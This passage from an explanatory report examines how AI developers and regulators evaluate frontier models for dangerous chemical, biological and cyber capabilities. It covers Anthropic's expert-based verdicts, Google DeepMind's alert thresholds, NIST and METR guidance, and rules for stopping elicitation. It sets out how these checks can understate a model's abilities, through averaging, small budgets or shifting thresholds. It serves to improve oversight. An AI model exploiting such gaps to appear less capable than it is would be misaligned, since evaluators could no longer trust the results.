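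The result closest to its threshold was on a test of predicting whether a virus could still package its genetic material after small changes to its outer shell. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. That gap allows for some error in the score, but it is less certain that 0.600 is the right threshold.

Each test also averages results across its own questions. The virology score, for instance, covers 322 questions. A model could provide all the knowledge needed for one dangerous procedure and still fall below the threshold because it does poorly on the other questions.

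### Verdicts that rest on a few experts

Anthropic relied more heavily on human judgment when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 against its CB-2 threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it would replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, mainly because experts who worked with the model found that it lacked strategic judgment and did not provide expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance.

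Based on the public evidence, outside reviewers agreed with the conclusion but had doubts about how Anthropic reached it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert's session counted as one attempt, three sessions without a dangerous result would rule out only success rates above 63%, and nine would rule out only those above 28%.

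That calculation is too harsh, because an expert learns much more from a session than whether the model succeeded. A chemist can see that a model misunderstands the basic problem and would keep failing. But how much weight to give a session is a matter of judgment, which is a good reason to have someone else check it. The reviewers were concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a version of the model to test for some other risks.

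The reviewers also questioned the budget for an automated test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Human participants had at most two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, which they priced at $50. They estimated the pay of comparable researchers at $150 to $250 an hour and concluded that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

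METR's 2024 protocol sets a useful standard by requiring a token budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour. That labour cost between $300 (two hours at $150 an hour) and $750 (three hours at $250 an hour), so the budget should have been at least $600 to $1,500. At the reviewers' price, that buys 12 to 30 million tokens. A low score with one million tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, though the wider verdict didn't depend on this test alone.

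### Alert thresholds and discretion

Google DeepMind also leaves much of the decision to experts, but it specifies in advance what should prompt their review. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe harms.

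Each level has its own precautions. A model that reaches the cyber level needs protection against cyber misuse even if it is harmless in biology, so Google doesn't average across these areas. It sets an "alert threshold" in each area to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, but Google gives no formula for combining them.

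When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This is less worrying than moving the boundary in a clinical trial after seeing the results, because the alert only leads to a closer examination. But if Google raises the threshold several times, later models can become more capable before anyone looks closely.

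Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Such subjectivity is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

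Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments in frameworks published before Google's current version, and what companies do may differ from those commitments. Their criticism still applies to a rule with no formula, because if a company doesn't say how many test results, or which ones, would change its verdict, outsiders can't calculate its error rate or tell whether it followed its plan.

### Official guidance on aggregation and stopping

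Government guidance gives some support to the any-pathway rule. In its best-practice document of July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to choose a statistic that fits their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or worst-case statistics for risk assessment. For a dangerous capability, the worst case is the task on which the model does best, so an evaluator who follows this advice should report the highest success rate as well as the average.

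The network doesn't give a rule for when to stop testing. It advises evaluators to balance the number of trials against their budget and to use a power analysis to choose the number of test items. This advice doesn't establish how many failures are enough to clear a task, or when further elicitation has become pointless. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers to other sources, including METR's 2024 protocol, for the special problems of testing agents.

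One of its recommendations needs adapting for a hazard suite. The recommendation is to develop prompts and settings on roughly 70% to 80% of the items and report results on the remaining 20% to 30%. In the example suite, that would leave only four to six tasks for the final test and at least 14 pathways with no reported result. Evaluators can avoid this by writing several variants of every task and splitting them between the two sets, so that each pathway appears in both.

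The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The draft also recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items as well as overall statistics, which would let a reader see that a model succeeded at one dangerous task even if its average score was low.

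The Princeton researchers comment on each practice in the draft but mention no rule for ending an evaluation. They object that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. In their own research they run each task five times, which helps show whether a model behaves consistently but is far short of the 29 attempts needed to clear a task in the example suite.

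CAISI, part of NIST, has also tested generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method for analysing benchmark scores, on data from 22 language models. It found that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Such methods usually pull the estimate for an unusual task towards the average of the others. This improves most estimates, but an evaluator looking for one exceptional task should still check each task's raw results.

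Advice on when to stop elicitation comes mainly from outside government. METR asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. If a developer's team fails to find large gains in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will find them without a large effort. It warns that the team might have missed an easy trick, and that general progress in agent software could make improvements easier later.

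The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends that evaluators decide how much elicitation to do by considering how much the relevant adversaries would realistically invest and which techniques they could use. Evaluators may also leave a margin for better techniques or put an expiry date on the result. If a model is only slightly better than its predecessor, they may be able to use earlier tests to estimate the gains from elicitation instead of starting again.

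The forum also describes a way to avoid most of the testing. A developer can compare a new model with an older one it has already judged safe, and accept the new model if it is less capable. Under the any-pathway rule, this works only if the new model is no better on any pathway. If it is worse on 19 tasks but better on the twentieth, its average score may fall while its most dangerous ability improves, so the evaluator has to test the twentieth task in full.
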